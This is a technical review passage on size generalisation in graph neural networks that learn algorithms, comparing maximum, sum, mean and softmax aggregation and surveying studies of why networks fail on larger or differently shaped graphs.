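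Whether a sum network can replace a maximum network at all sizes depends on the nodes' starting values. If these all lie between 0 and 1, Rosenbluth and colleagues show that a sum network can approximate any maximum or mean network on every graph. However, the sum network they construct grows with the required accuracy, and exponentially with the number of layers it imitates. Breadth-first search is an easy case, because capping the sum of the bits at 1 gives exactly their maximum.

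If the numbers have no upper limit, a sum network can no longer replace a maximum or mean network. Suppose a central node has *k* neighbours that all hold the same whole number *c*, and its task is to output *c*. The maximum and the mean are both *c*, but the sum is *kc*. A sum network can find *k* by adding up a 1 from each neighbour, but it would then have to divide *kc* by *k*. The small networks usually used inside a graph neural network consist of finitely many linear pieces and cannot divide accurately over an unlimited range. The proof shows that on these graphs the output of a sum network is always one of finitely many polynomials of a restricted kind, and that no finite set of such polynomials stays close to *c* for all *k* and *c*. The theorem covers graphs without edge weights, but a very similar task arises in Bellman-Ford whenever all of a node's neighbours offer the same distance.

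The researchers also trained two-layer networks on this task, with *k* and *c* between 1 and 100, and tested them on values up to 1,000. The mean network's relative error stayed below 0.0001. They did not test the maximum separately because it gives the same values as the mean on these graphs. With 500 neighbours, the sum network's relative error was about 1 even when *c* was within the training range, which is about as bad as always answering 0. The error rose further for larger *c*.

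Mean aggregation also has a limit. Suppose one neighbour holds either 0 or 1, all others hold 0, and the central node must output that neighbour's number. Rosenbluth and colleagues prove that no mean network can do this for every number of neighbours. This is the same dilution problem as in the leakage example, but without a leak. The theorem is consistent with the 2019 remark that breadth-first search is learnable with every aggregation, because nodes in those experiments had a limited number of neighbours.

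### Tasks that need a sum or a mean

The maximum is a poor choice for some tasks, and counting is the simplest of them. If all *k* neighbours of a node hold 1, their sum is *k*, but their maximum and mean are both 1, whatever *k* is. Rosenbluth and colleagues show that on such graphs the output of any given maximum or mean network stays below a fixed bound, so it cannot grow with the number of neighbours.

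Some tasks need more than one operation. Finding the largest degree in a graph, for example, requires a sum over each node's neighbours to get its degree, and then a maximum over all nodes. Xu and colleagues proved that a network with this combination can learn the task and extrapolate if the training graphs are varied enough, while a network that sums in both places does not extrapolate well. A network that takes the maximum over neighbours would never obtain the degrees.

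Levin, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *On Transferring Transferability*, offer a more general way to match an operation to a task. They consider when a small input and a larger one are equivalent. The larger input might be the small one with zeros added (zero-padding) or with every entry repeated several times (duplication). A function can carry over from small inputs to large ones only if it gives equivalent answers for equivalent inputs. The table applies this condition to the messages that arrive at one node.

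| Messages | Maximum | Sum | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| 1, 3, 0, 0 (zero-padding) | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 3, 3 (duplication) | 3 | 8 | 2 |

Reachability should not change if a node gains unreached neighbours, which send 0, or if every neighbour appears twice. Of maximum, sum and mean, only the maximum is unaffected by both changes. A count of reached neighbours should double when every neighbour appears twice, so it requires a sum. The share of reached neighbours should stay the same under duplication but fall when unreached neighbours are added, so it requires a mean.

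PageRank, which scores nodes by the scores of their neighbours, is a well-known algorithm based on a mean. In the version that Wittig and colleagues use, for graphs without edge weights, each node's new score is

$$r_u^{(t)} = (1-\xi) + \xi \cdot \frac{1}{\deg(u)} \sum_{v \in N(u)} r_v^{(t-1)},$$

where *ξ* is a fixed number between 0 and 1. A mean network with *K* layers can carry out *K* rounds of this exactly, and the remaining error is at most $\xi^K$. With *ξ* = 0.85, 29 rounds bring it below 0.01 on a graph of any size. A maximum would keep only the highest-scoring neighbour and ignore the rest.

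Rosenbluth and colleagues prove that even a network that uses all three operations cannot compute a function of the number of neighbours on graphs of all sizes unless the function eventually approaches a polynomial. This rules out computing the square root of that number or whether it is odd or even.

### Degrees without an upper limit

The sum's ability to count also excludes it from a guarantee that Wittig and colleagues proved in 2026. Under certain conditions, a network with a low enough training loss on a finite set of graphs is accurate on graphs of every size. One condition is that every possible input must be close to one of a finite set of examples, using a distance chosen so that the network's output changes only at a limited rate as the input changes. Networks with maximum, minimum, mean or normalised (rescaled) sum aggregation meet this condition.

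If degrees have no upper limit, no finite set of examples can come arbitrarily close to every input of a network with a plain sum. A one-layer sum network can output a node's degree. Suppose its output changes by at most *L* per unit of distance between nodes. Nodes of different degrees differ in output by at least 1, so they must be at least 1/*L* apart. In complete graphs, where an edge joins every pair of nodes, the degree can be any whole number, so no finite set of examples can come closer than 1/*L* to all these nodes.

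This does not prove that sum networks cannot learn an algorithm, because the theorem gives sufficient conditions and a network that violates them may still generalize. Wittig and colleagues describe such functions only as "possibly" not learnable, and their argument no longer applies if degrees have an upper limit.

### Attention weights flatten

Attention might seem to avoid the choice between maximum and mean. A graph attention network computes a score $s_i$ for each of *n* incoming messages and takes a weighted average, usually with weights given by the softmax function:

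$$\alpha_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{s_j}}.$$

If one message has a much higher score than the others, the result is close to that message alone, as with a maximum. If all scores are equal, the result is the mean. But the weights also depend on the number of messages. A message that scores 5 points higher than all others gets 97% of the weight among 5 messages, 60% among 100 and 1.5% among 10,000.

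In *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) proved that if the highest and lowest of *n* scores never differ by more than a fixed *δ*, no softmax weight can be larger than $e^{\delta}/n$, so every weight shrinks toward zero as *n* grows. They also trained a network with a single attention step to find the largest item in a set and predict one of its features. After training on sets of at most 16 items, the network was right 98.6% of the time on sets of 16, 89.7% on sets of 128, 53.8% on sets of 1,024 and 12.4% on sets of 16,384.

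Sharpening the weights at test time, by an amount that depended on how evenly they were spread, raised accuracy only to 57.7% at 1,024 items and 14.0% at 16,384. Replacing the softmax with a strict maximum after training is not a good solution either, because the highest score does not always belong to the right item.

In a graph attention network, only a node's neighbours compete for weight, so flattening depends on the node's degree, not the size of the graph. It does not occur on grids, where degrees stay small. Flattening cannot explain all of attention's difficulties. In the 2019 experiments, the best network that attended only to neighbours found the right preceding node 60.37% of the time even at 20 nodes, the training size, and 44.90% of the time at 100.

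### Reading a gap between maximum and sum

If a maximum network stays accurate on larger graphs and a sum network does not, the maximum probably suits the task better. But the designers chose the maximum, so the network did not learn this advantage. In the leakage example, both networks learn the same messages, with the same error of 0.02, but only the maximum network gives the right answers at degree 100. This difference does not show that the maximum network learned breadth-first search and the sum network memorised small graphs.

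The gap between maximum and sum also does not show whether a network has learned breadth-first search or a rival rule. The rule that answers 2 for every non-neighbour of the source needs only one round of maximum aggregation, which is enough to determine whether each node neighbours the source. Leaks in a sum would spoil this rule at high degrees just as they spoil breadth-first search. Maximum would therefore outperform sum even if both networks followed this rule and neither performed a search.

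Passing a test at high degree is much better evidence of accurate messages for a sum network than for a maximum network. For a sum network with threshold 0.59 to be right at a node with 10,000 unreached neighbours, the leak must be no more than 0.000059, unless the network has learned to correct for the degree. A maximum network gives the right answer there even with a leak of 0.5.

A sum network can fail on larger graphs because nodes receive more messages, or for other reasons, such as longer routes. Researchers can separate these causes by testing the network on larger graphs with unchanged degrees and on training-size graphs with higher degrees. If it fails only when degrees rise, the likely cause is the accumulation of messages.

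A good choice of aggregation does not guarantee correct answers either. The best network of 2019 had the maximum built in, but its accuracy still fell to 67.66% at 1,500 nodes, so the errors must have come from the parts it had to learn.

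## How much of the algorithm is learned, and how much is built in?

Larger graphs can have longer routes, and so larger distances, which means the learned parts of a network, *M* and *U*, may receive numbers outside their training range. How they handle those numbers determines how much of the algorithm can be learned in training and how much the designer has to build in.

### Straight lines outside the training range

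*M* and *U* are usually feedforward networks with the ReLU activation, a function that returns its input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Within the training range, such a network can imitate a curve with many short linear pieces. Xu and colleagues studied what it does beyond that range, and proved that it soon continues in a straight line. For a trained network *f*, any direction *v* from the origin and any step *h* > 0,

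$$\frac{f(tv+hv)-f(tv)}{h}\ \longrightarrow\ \beta_v \quad\text{as } t\to\infty,$$

where the slope $\beta_v$ depends only on the direction and the training data. The slope is within *ε* of its final value once *t* is of the order of 1/*ε*. The proof covers networks with two layers, trained with squared error in what theorists call the neural tangent kernel regime. In this regime the network is infinitely wide, starts from suitably scaled random parameters and learns by infinitely small steps.

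No real network meets these conditions, so the researchers also tested ordinary ones, with two or four layers and widths of 64 to 512, on more than 2,000 combinations of datasets and training settings. For each combination, they picked 5,000 random directions, collected 100 predictions along each direction from the edge of the training data outwards, and fitted a straight line to each set. R-squared, which measures how well the line fits and equals 1 for a perfect fit, was above 0.99 in more than 96% of cases, though the paper's main text reports this as "always". For comparison, the curve *x*² between 1 and 11 has an R-squared of about 0.96.

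Suppose a network learns *x*² from examples between −1 and 1, then extends the curve beyond that range as a straight line with the slope it has at the edge. At *x* = 5 it predicts 9, but *x*² is 25. In the experiments, networks failed in this way on quadratic, cosine and square-root functions, but extrapolated linear functions well.

A network that extrapolates in a straight line can still get the slope wrong. In a second theorem, Xu and colleagues show that a network of the same kind learns a linear function correctly everywhere if it has enough training data and the data cover every direction from the origin. When they held one input constant in training, or allowed it only positive values, errors outside the training range were much larger. Similarly, if every edge in the training graphs has weight 1, "distance plus weight" and "distance plus 1" fit the data equally well, so training gives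 no reason to prefer the first.

### Why the minimum has to be supplied

With minimum aggregation, *M* only has to learn the Bellman-Ford update's addition, which is linear. If it gets the slopes right on distances up to 10, it will also add 7 to 40 correctly.

With sum aggregation, *M* and *U* must compute the minimum themselves. Suppose *M* turns each candidate distance *c* into a message and has become linear for large *c*, so that the message is α*c* + β. A node with candidates 50 and 70 then receives the sum 120α + 2β, and so does a node with candidates 60 and 60. The right answers are 50 and 60, but *U* gets the same input in both cases and cannot return both. Longer message vectors don't help, because every entry has the same problem. The exponential message can recover a minimum from a sum, but it doesn't help either, because a ReLU network approximates the exponential only within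 its training range.

Within the range of its training data, *M* can be as nonlinear as the task requires. A sum network may therefore do well on distances in that range but be unable to handle longer ones.

### Linear algorithmic alignment

A network is algorithmically aligned with an algorithm when their structures match, so that each of the network's modules has only a simple function to learn. When the test data resemble the training data, these simple functions can include curved ones. For extrapolation, Xu and colleagues propose a stricter condition called linear algorithmic alignment. A network meets this condition if it could compute the target with a linear function in place of each learned module. They hypothesize that, for any desired accuracy, such a network can learn the target to that accuracy by gradient descent from some training set drawn from only part of the possible inputs.

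The hypothesis is only that a suitable training set exists, not that any training set will do. The researchers prove it only for a simplified case, finding the largest degree in a graph. Their theorem on linear functions doesn't prove it for shortest paths, because the theorem requires training data that covers all directions from the origin, and positive edge weights can't do that.

The first of three tasks used to test the idea was finding the largest degree of any node in a graph. The network was trained on 5,000 graphs of 20 to 30 nodes and tested on random graphs of 50 to 100 nodes. Taking the maximum over all nodes worked better than summing, as the theory predicts, but only with suitable training graphs. Errors were low after training on trees, complete graphs or varied random graphs, and higher after training on cycles, ladders or graphs in which every node has degree 4. Every node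 in a cycle has degree 2, for example, so a network can fit those training graphs perfectly by always answering 2.

The theorem describes each training graph by four numbers: its largest degree, its smallest degree, and each of those degrees multiplied by the number of nodes that have it. If these vectors span all four dimensions, the network learns the task. Training sets of only complete graphs don't meet this condition, because the largest and smallest degrees of a complete graph are equal. Networks trained on them still extrapolated well, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

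In the second task, the network had to return the length of the shortest route between two marked nodes. Training graphs had 20 to 40 nodes and edge weights from 1 to 5, while test graphs had 50 to 70 nodes and weights of up to 10. Minimum aggregation again extrapolated better than sum aggregation. When the researchers varied the edge probability of the training graphs from 0.05 to 1, the error was high at both ends and lower in between. They suggest that networks trained on very sparse or very dense graphs learn degenerate solutions. Very sparse graphs may have this effect because they often contain only one route between the marked nodes, so the task requires no comparison of routes. Complete graphs of this size may have it because they offer so many detours that nearly all shortest distances are below 4, which leaves very few long distances in the training data.

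The researchers also gave the network three rounds and chose only pairs of nodes whose shortest route had at most three edges, so the algorithm never needed more than three rounds, even on the larger test graphs.

The third task was to predict the velocities of three stars a moment later. The network trained with a central star of 100 kg and the others between 0.02 and 9 kg, at least 30 metres apart. The tests either doubled the masses or moved the stars to within 1 to 20 metres of each other. A network that received only masses, positions and velocities failed to extrapolate. It did better when the researchers gave each edge the value

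$$\frac{m_v\,(x_v-x_u)}{\lVert x_v-x_u\rVert^3},$$

where *m* is a star's mass and *x* its position. This value adds no information, since the network could in principle compute it from the other inputs. But it is Newton's law of gravitation without the constant. All that remains is to add up these values, multiply by a constant and add the old velocity. It would be odd to credit the network with having discovered gravitation.

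### What the designer supplies

The question of how much is learned also arises for Bellman-Ford. The table lists what Nerem and colleagues build into their shortest-path networks and training data, and which part of the algorithm each item provides.

| Supplied by the designer | Part of Bellman-Ford it provides |
|---|---|
| Messages only along edges | A node considers only its neighbours |
| The same *M* and *U* at every node | One rule for graphs of any size |
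| Minimum aggregation | The choice of the best candidate |
| An edge of weight 0 from each node to itself | A node can keep its old distance |
| 0 at the source and a large number elsewhere | The starting values |
| At least *K* layers, and *K*-step distances as targets | The length of the run |

Benchmark experiments often also supply hints and the number of steps the true algorithm takes. Hints can contain a lot of the algorithm. For insertion sort, which puts a list in order by inserting one item at a time, *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort* (2026) describes hints that include the two positions the algorithm is currently working on. With these hints, the network doesn't have to discover how the algorithm moves through the list. Someone also has to choose what the hints record, which *Tackling GNARLy Problems* (2025) calls non-trivial because hints must contain enough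 information to guide the network without adding unnecessary complexity.

What is left to learn in the shortest-path case is small. Nerem and colleagues give an example with five parameters, here called *p*, *q*, *r*, *s* and *b*. With σ for ReLU and $x_u$ for a neighbour's current distance, a node's new distance is

$$\sigma\Big(r\,\min_{u}\,\sigma\big(p\,x_u+q\,w_{uv}+s\big)+b\Big).$$

This is the Bellman-Ford update whenever *rp* = 1, *rq* = 1 and *rs* + *b* = 0, for instance with *p* = *q* = 2, *r* = 0.5 and *s* = *b* = 0. Training has to find one of these many solutions, which means learning to add two numbers with equal weight and no offset. Larger networks have many more parameters but need to learn the same function.

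Success on large graphs shows that the design works, as well as the training. Someone who knew Bellman-Ford chose the minimum, the starting values and the number of rounds, and these choices would suit the task whatever the training data were. "The network has learned Bellman-Ford" can mean that the finished network runs the algorithm, or that training produced the algorithm. The reference networks of Saldyt and Kambhampati fully fit the first meaning but not the second, because their parameters were set by hand.

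### The same design with different parameters

Defenders of the inference can reply that the design runs the algorithm only if training finds suitable parameters. In the five-parameter network, suppose training ends with *rp* = 0.99 and everything else exact. Along a route of edges with weight 1, the distance passed on is 2.97 after three edges, a 1% error, but 63.4 instead of 100 after 100 edges. A network that is right after 100 edges must have learned *rp* very precisely, and no choice of aggregation could have provided that value. A test in which every route has at most three edges, like the one Xu and colleagues used, gives much weaker evidence of such precise learning.

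Experiments support the reply. *Fitting Every Hint Is Not Enough* (Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi, 2026) trained the same network on breadth-first search 23 times, changing only the random starting parameters and the order of the training examples. The design supplied nearly everything the network needed. Each node received its source mark, its own degree, and both the mean and the maximum of its neighbours' encoded "reached" marks, and a fixed rule kept reached nodes reached. A single round could therefore express the whole update. The network was trained with hints on 6,000 random graphs of 4 to 16 nodes.

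The hardest test graphs were chains of 32 or 64 groups, each made of 16 nodes all joined to each other. At both lengths, 17 of the 23 networks got every node right on every graph. The other six networks marked some nodes as reached before the search got to them, although each had reproduced every hint on all 6,000 training graphs. So neither the design nor a perfect fit to the hints guaranteed success, and the 17 successes depended on the parameters that training happened to find.

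The six failures involved the degree input, which breadth-first search doesn't need. When the researchers trained without it, all 23 networks passed, though the true failure rate could still be as high as 12%. The improvement strengthens the case for crediting the design, since it came from people who knew which input to remove. When they also replaced the means over neighbours with sums, only 8 of 23 passed.

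Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi also tested one built-in part without a network. The task was to identify, for each node, the node from which the search reaches it. A fixed rule derived the answer from the times at which nodes were marked as reached. They replaced the network's output with simple stand-ins, such as treating all nodes as reached. With these stand-ins, the rule never got a whole graph right on graphs with more than 16 nodes, so a network that does must contribute something itself. The same control would be useful for other built-in parts, because it gives the score that training has to beat.

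### Training with fewer supplied parts

Researchers can also find out what training contributes by giving the network less help. Hints improved results in the 2019 comparison, but by 2023 networks without them were competitive. *GraphBench* (2025) attributes strong earlier results to networks that received hints and graph invariants (precomputed properties of the graph). It introduces 21 datasets for seven classic graph algorithms, with larger and different kinds of graphs in the tests than in training. Its baseline networks performed well but did not extrapolate perfectly.

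A network can generalize to larger inputs without training on hints, which are labels for an algorithm's intermediate steps. Yu, Zeng and Ye (2026), in *FloydNet*, trained one network for each of the 30 algorithms in the CLRS benchmark, on inputs of size 16. At size 64, average accuracy was 96.64%, compared with 82.89% for the best message-passing network they compared it with. Removing the hints improved results on most tasks, and the advantage remained in tests at sizes up to 256.

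But FloydNet has a different kind of help built in, a structure taken from the Floyd-Warshall algorithm. That algorithm finds the shortest distances between all pairs of nodes by checking whether a detour through a node *j* is shorter. Unlike a standard message-passing network, FloydNet keeps a vector for every ordered pair of nodes (*i*, *k*) and updates it from the pairs (*i*, *j*) and (*j*, *k*) for every possible *j*. Information doesn't have to travel edge by edge, so the number of rounds matters less. The designers removed the hints and also built in more of the structure, and the comparison doesn't separate the effects of the two changes.

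FloydNet leaves the aggregation partly to training. Floyd-Warshall takes a minimum over detours, while FloydNet takes an average weighted by a softmax computed from the data. This worked at 256 nodes, but softmax weights can flatten as the number of candidates grows, so it isn't guaranteed to work at 10,000. Leaving more to training has not always helped. In the comparison by Yu and colleagues, a 2024 network by Kaijia Xu and Petar Veličković that replaces the fixed aggregation with a learned recurrent one averaged 75.78%, while an older network with a fixed aggregation averaged 80.04%.

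Yu and colleagues also trained FloydNet on the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through all nodes. No known efficient algorithm always solves it. After training on graphs of up to 100 nodes with random edge weights, the network produced ten candidate tours for each graph of 101 to 200 nodes, and for 99.8% of these graphs at least one tour was optimal. The training labels came from an exact solver that searches through possible tours and rules out large groups at a time. The network received only the solver's finished tours, and nobody concludes from its success on larger graphs that it has learned the solver's search procedure.

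## In what ways do networks fail on larger or differently shaped graphs, and what does each failure mean?

A network that gives wrong answers on larger graphs may have learned no algorithm, only rules that fit the training graphs. Or it may follow the right procedure with imprecise arithmetic, or carry out each step correctly but stop at the wrong time. All three can produce the same drop in accuracy. To tell them apart, researchers change one property of the test at a time and see which change restores accuracy.

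### Unfamiliar neighbourhoods

*From Local Structures to Size Generalization in Graph Neural Networks* (Yehudai, Fetaya and colleagues, 2021) uses a node's *d*-pattern to describe everything a network can know about that node after *d* rounds. The 0-pattern is the node's starting feature. For larger *d*, the *d*-pattern consists of the node's own (*d* − 1)-pattern and the number of neighbours with each (*d* − 1)-pattern.

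In the five-node graph with edges S–A, S–B, A–B, B–C and C–D, and no features or weights, all nodes have the same 0-pattern. The 1-pattern is the degree, which is 2 for S, A and C, 3 for B and 1 for D. The 2-pattern separates C from S and A, because C's neighbours have degrees 3 and 1, while the neighbours of S and of A have degrees 3 and 2. S and A share the same *d*-pattern for every *d*, so no message-passing network can give them different outputs unless one of them is marked, for example as the source.

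A network with *d* layers always gives the same output to nodes with the same *d*-pattern. Yehudai and colleagues also prove that, for any finite list of *d*-patterns and any choice of outputs, some network with *d* + 2 layers produces exactly those outputs. Such a network works like a lookup table, and it can have any entries for patterns that never occur in training. Suppose a *d*-layer network can solve a task that has one answer per graph, and every large graph contains at least one pattern absent from the small ones. Then some network with at most *d* + 3 layers is perfect on the small graphs and arbitrarily wrong on all the large ones.

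Counting edges is a simple example. The correct method adds up the degrees of all nodes and halves the total. A bad network could use the true degree up to 10 and replace any higher degree with 0. It would be correct on every graph whose nodes all have degree 10 or less, but on a star with 11 outer nodes it would count 5.5 edges instead of 11.

The theorem shows only that bad solutions exist, so an experiment tested whether training finds them. A "teacher" network with random, fixed parameters labelled the graphs, and a "student" network of the same design but twice the width learned to reproduce the labels. This guaranteed that a solution for all sizes existed. The students trained on Erdős-Rényi graphs of 40 to 50 nodes with edge probability 0.3, and their error on new graphs of these sizes was effectively zero. The error rose as the test graphs grew to 150 nodes at the same edge probability,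 but it rose far less when the edge probability was lowered to keep degrees constant.

These networks used sum aggregation, so part of the error may come from messages building up at high-degree nodes. But on graphs of 100 nodes, the error was lowest at an edge probability of 0.15, which gives an average degree of about 15, close to the training average of about 13. The error was also larger on sparser graphs, where nodes receive fewer messages, so unfamiliar degrees increased the error whether they were higher or lower than in training.

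This kind of failure most strongly suggests that a network has learned no general procedure. A correct solution was available, but the training data did not single it out, and the student networks learned something else. It is less clear how far the analysis applies to textbook algorithms. *Towards Better Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Tasks* objects that these algorithms often take so many rounds that a node's neighbourhood covers the whole graph. Almost every larger graph then contains new patterns, including graphs on which trained networks succeed, so new patterns make failure possible but not inevitable.

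*GraphUniverse* (2025) shows that the effect of graph size depends on the task. It trained networks on graphs of 50 to 200 nodes and tested them on graphs of up to 700. Accuracy fell by only about 2% on finding communities, which depends mostly on a node's surroundings. GIN, a common message-passing network, did well at counting all the triangles in a graph at the training sizes but failed on larger graphs.

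### More nodes or more neighbours

*Towards Better Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Tasks* uses regular graphs to separate the effect of size from that of degree. In the size test, networks were trained on graphs with 16 nodes and tested on graphs with 32, all of degree 4. In the degree test, all graphs had 32 nodes, and the degree rose from 4 in training to 8 in testing. The combined test changed both, from 16 nodes of degree 4 to 32 nodes of degree 8. The networks used maximum aggregation, 100,000 training graphs and no hints. The first figure in each cell is node accuracy, or its equivalent for algorithms that give answers for edges or pairs of nodes, and the second is graph accuracy.

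| Algorithm | More nodes | Higher degree | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | 99.92% / 97.77% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| Bellman-Ford | 99.57% / 87.53% | 99.40% / 82.97% | 99.48% / 84.93% |
| Depth-first search | 81.76% / 3.67% | 98.91% / 81.57% | 74.63% / 0.13% |
| Prim | 95.33% / 53.20% | 85.72% / 4.47% | 87.02% / 6.67% |
| Kruskal | 61.66% / 0% | 51.69% / 0% | 49.80% / 0% |
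| Floyd-Warshall | 64.51% / 0% | 51.98% / 0% | 63.84% / 0% |

Performance on depth-first search fell mainly because of size. The algorithm visits nodes one at a time, so twice as many nodes means about twice as many steps, while breadth-first search needs only about one more round on these graphs. Performance on Prim's algorithm fell mainly because of degree, as it did on Kruskal's, which builds the same lightest tree by considering edges in order of weight. The researchers also count Floyd-Warshall among the algorithms affected by degree. But its network got no graph fully right in the size test either, and it did 12 points better when both properties changed than when only the degree did, so the effects of the two shifts do not simply add up. The networks in the degree test had also trained on larger graphs than the others, so the columns differ in training as well as in the test.

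The network's failure at depth-first search on larger graphs came partly from the index values the benchmark gives to nodes. The algorithm always continues to the unvisited neighbour with the lowest index, and node *i* of *n* has the index value (*i* − 1)/*n*. A network that was perfect on 16-node graphs failed when given the first 16 nodes of a 64-node graph, with the edges between them. This is again a 16-node graph of the familiar kind, but its index values run from 0 to about 0.25 instead of 0 to about 1. The network could have had the right search procedure and still been unable to compare index values that were closer together than in training. Training with randomly spaced index values raised accuracy on 64-node graphs only from 25.36% to 31.71%, so most of the failure remained.

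The number of steps can also differ greatly between graphs of the same size. In *SALSA-CLRS*, performance on breadth-first search stayed stable on larger Erdős-Rényi graphs but fell on large Delaunay graphs, which connect nearby points in the plane into triangles. Depth-first search showed the opposite pattern. Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi found that, at 800 nodes, the node farthest from the source was about 4 edges away on average in Erdős-Rényi graphs and 17 in Delaunay graphs. Node accuracy obscured much of the decline in performance, staying near 100% while almost every large graph contained at least one error.

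Veličković and colleagues saw a similar effect of graph shape in 2019, when they trained their maximum network on 20-node graphs from a single family and tested it on 100-node graphs. The table shows how often it identified the preceding node on the shortest route.

| Training graphs | Tested on trees | Tested on Erdős-Rényi graphs | Tested on community graphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trees | 97.33% | 85.94% | 64.04% |
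| Erdős-Rényi | 63.26% | 93.94% | 86.38% |

The number of nodes rises fivefold in every cell, so size alone cannot explain the differences. Trees have only one route between any two nodes, so a network's success on larger trees is no evidence that it can choose between routes. Erdős-Rényi graphs do require that choice, but a network trained on them encounters much longer routes when tested on random trees.

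### Distances out of range, and near-ties

Longer routes bring larger distances as well as more rounds. *Latent Space Representations of Neural Algorithmic Reasoners* (Mirjanić, Pascanu and Veličković, 2023) separated these effects in a Bellman-Ford network whose only nonlinear operation was the maximum. Edge weights lay between 0 and 1. When the edge probability of the test graphs was lowered from 0.5 to 0.25, the average distance between nodes rose from 0.15 to 1.1, and accuracy fell from 93% to 87%. Scaling down all the edge weights returned accuracy to its earlier level, although the graphs were just as sparse. This scaling doesn't change the shortest routes Bellman-Ford finds, because it multiplies every distance by the same factor.

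The network therefore had a rule that worked on the sparser graphs as long as distances stayed small. Its error rate climbed as its distance estimates rose from 0.75 to 1.5, and above 1.5 it got every node wrong, possibly because small errors in slope matter more at larger distances. A slope 2% too high adds 0.003 to a distance of 0.15 and 0.03 to a distance of 1.5, which is enough to reverse a close comparison.

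This network was generally weak at close comparisons. Nearly all its wrong final answers had been right in an earlier round, and it typically switched to the wrong answer when two routes had similar lengths. Only about 1% of nodes never had a right answer. If the network's estimates are off by up to 0.02, it will always rank routes of length 0.50 and 0.55 correctly, but it may confuse 0.50 with 0.51.

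To find out whether the network had learned a simpler rule, the researchers compared its answers with those of Bellman-Ford and three deliberately faulty versions of it. One used only the weight of the last edge, one multiplied distances by a constant, and one added noise. The network's answers were closest to those of the correct algorithm and clearly different from those of the last-edge version, which is good evidence against that shortcut. Together with the near-ties and the recovery after rescaling, this result fits a network that follows the right procedure with imprecise arithmetic better than one that follows no procedure.

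Mirjanić and colleagues proposed a remedy for each problem. For near-ties, they replaced the maximum with a softmax average, which stays close to the maximum but lets training adjust all the competing messages instead of only the largest. For large values, they multiplied all vectors by 0.9 after every round. They tested both remedies on Triplet-GMPNN, a stronger network, using the 30 algorithms of the CLRS benchmark and inputs four times the training size.

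The effects were modest. The softmax alone beat the original network on 15 of the 30 algorithms, the decay alone on 10, and the two together on 11. Some version with a remedy came first on 19 algorithms, which the researchers present as an improvement on the majority. But three of the four versions included a remedy, so if all four were equally good, we would expect one of those three to come first on 22 or 23. The clearest gain was on Floyd-Warshall, where accuracy rose from 8.55% to 32.52% with both changes. On Bellman-Ford, both changes together raised accuracy from 98.68% to 98.96%, but the decay alone lowered it to 84.53%, with large differences between training runs.

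Triplet-GMPNN already handled large distances well on Bellman-Ford, so there was also little to repair. Trouble with large values therefore comes from particular networks, not from the task. The decay keeps values in range, but it can also make distances that should differ by 1 nearly equal. If a network otherwise performed Bellman-Ford exactly, nodes 50 and 51 edges from the start of a line of weight-1 edges would first receive distances of 8.954 and 8.958.

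### Errors that build up over rounds

Suppose each round makes every stored distance 1% too large. A distance of 10 that should stay the same becomes 10.51 after 5 rounds and 27.05 after 100. The 5% error after five rounds changes the chosen route only in near-ties, but after 100 rounds the distance is useless. Errors in choosing nodes can also accumulate. If a network picks the right preceding node 99% of the time, independently at each node, it gets an entire 5-edge route right 95% of the time, but an entire 100-edge route only 37% of the time.

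Veličković and colleagues suspected this kind of build-up on grids, where a poor early decision affects everything further along a long route. After training on all seven graph families, their network found the right preceding node 83.77% of the time on 100-node grids and 97.83% on trees.

Errors don't have to build up. If a network's only error is to add 1% too much for each edge weight, a distance of 10 comes out as 10.1, whether the route has 5 edges or 100. If it rounds its values to 0 or 1 after each step, as breadth-first search allows, a 1% error disappears before the next step. In *Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning*, Rodionov and Prokhorenkova (2024) prevent small errors from carrying over by forcing a network's states to be combinations of finitely many predefined ones. They trained it on the algorithm's own state transitions and report perfect test scores on several algorithms.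 *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort* returns the network's vectors to discrete states after every step and reports perfect execution on lists of 64 and 128 items. Both designs also give the network more of the algorithm, so their success does not prove that accumulated error was the only fault in earlier networks.

Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi provide more direct evidence of drift. Their breadth-first search networks carry "reached" marks and a hidden vector for each node from round to round. The marks are always 0 or 1, but the hidden vectors are not rounded. When the researchers reset the hidden vectors to zero every four rounds and kept the marks, five of the six networks that had failed on long chains of dense groups worked correctly. The sixth made its first mistakes by round 5, so the resets had little time to help.

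The degree input, which was each node's degree divided by 8, set off the drift. In one network, when the researchers set this input to 1.6 at every node, the first mistake came after 48 rounds. It came after 16 rounds at 1.9 and after 2 rounds at 3.0. Nothing in training discouraged this behaviour, because 99% of the training graphs were at most five edges deep and high degrees were rare. Adding 200 graphs with denser groups to the training set prevented the failure in all 23 networks.

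The researchers also repaired the failing networks without retraining, by fixing the degree input at 1.0 for every node. All of them were then exact on all 21 test sets, including chains on which the search takes 77 rounds on average. So the six networks contained an update that carries out breadth-first search over long distances, but the degree input was disrupting it. Someone who saw only their failure on the dense chains might have concluded that they had just memorised small graphs.

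### Stopping too early or too late

Stopping a run too early leaves a recognisable pattern of errors. If Bellman-Ford stops after two rounds on the five-node graph, D still has its starting value and C has 6 instead of 4, while S, A and B are already correct. Once all distances are correct, extra rounds of the real algorithm change nothing.

Trained networks often lack this stability. When Mirjanić and colleagues stopped their Bellman-Ford network early, accuracy fell sharply, as expected if the network progresses at the same rate as the algorithm. Accuracy also fell, though by less, when they ran it longer than necessary. The network's update therefore differs from Bellman-Ford's once the distances are final, even if it works well before then.

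*PAR* (2026) gives a more extreme example from a task without graphs, in which a recurrent network must track a changing state through a sequence. After training on sequences of up to 32 items, the networks got 93.2% of 512-item sequences right when they ran for exactly the right number of rounds, but accuracy fell close to zero within a few extra rounds. With a learned stop signal, they got 92.9% right without being given the sequence length. On this task, a poor stopping rule could therefore make a nearly correct procedure look like a complete failure.

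A stop signal that is usually right at each step can still fail often over a whole run. The best 2019 network's signal was 97.82% accurate per step. If errors were independent, a signal with that accuracy would be right throughout a 10-round run only about 80% of the time. Accuracy also fell on larger graphs. For the 2019 sum and mean networks, the stop signal's accuracy dropped from about 98% at the training size to about 87% at 100 nodes.

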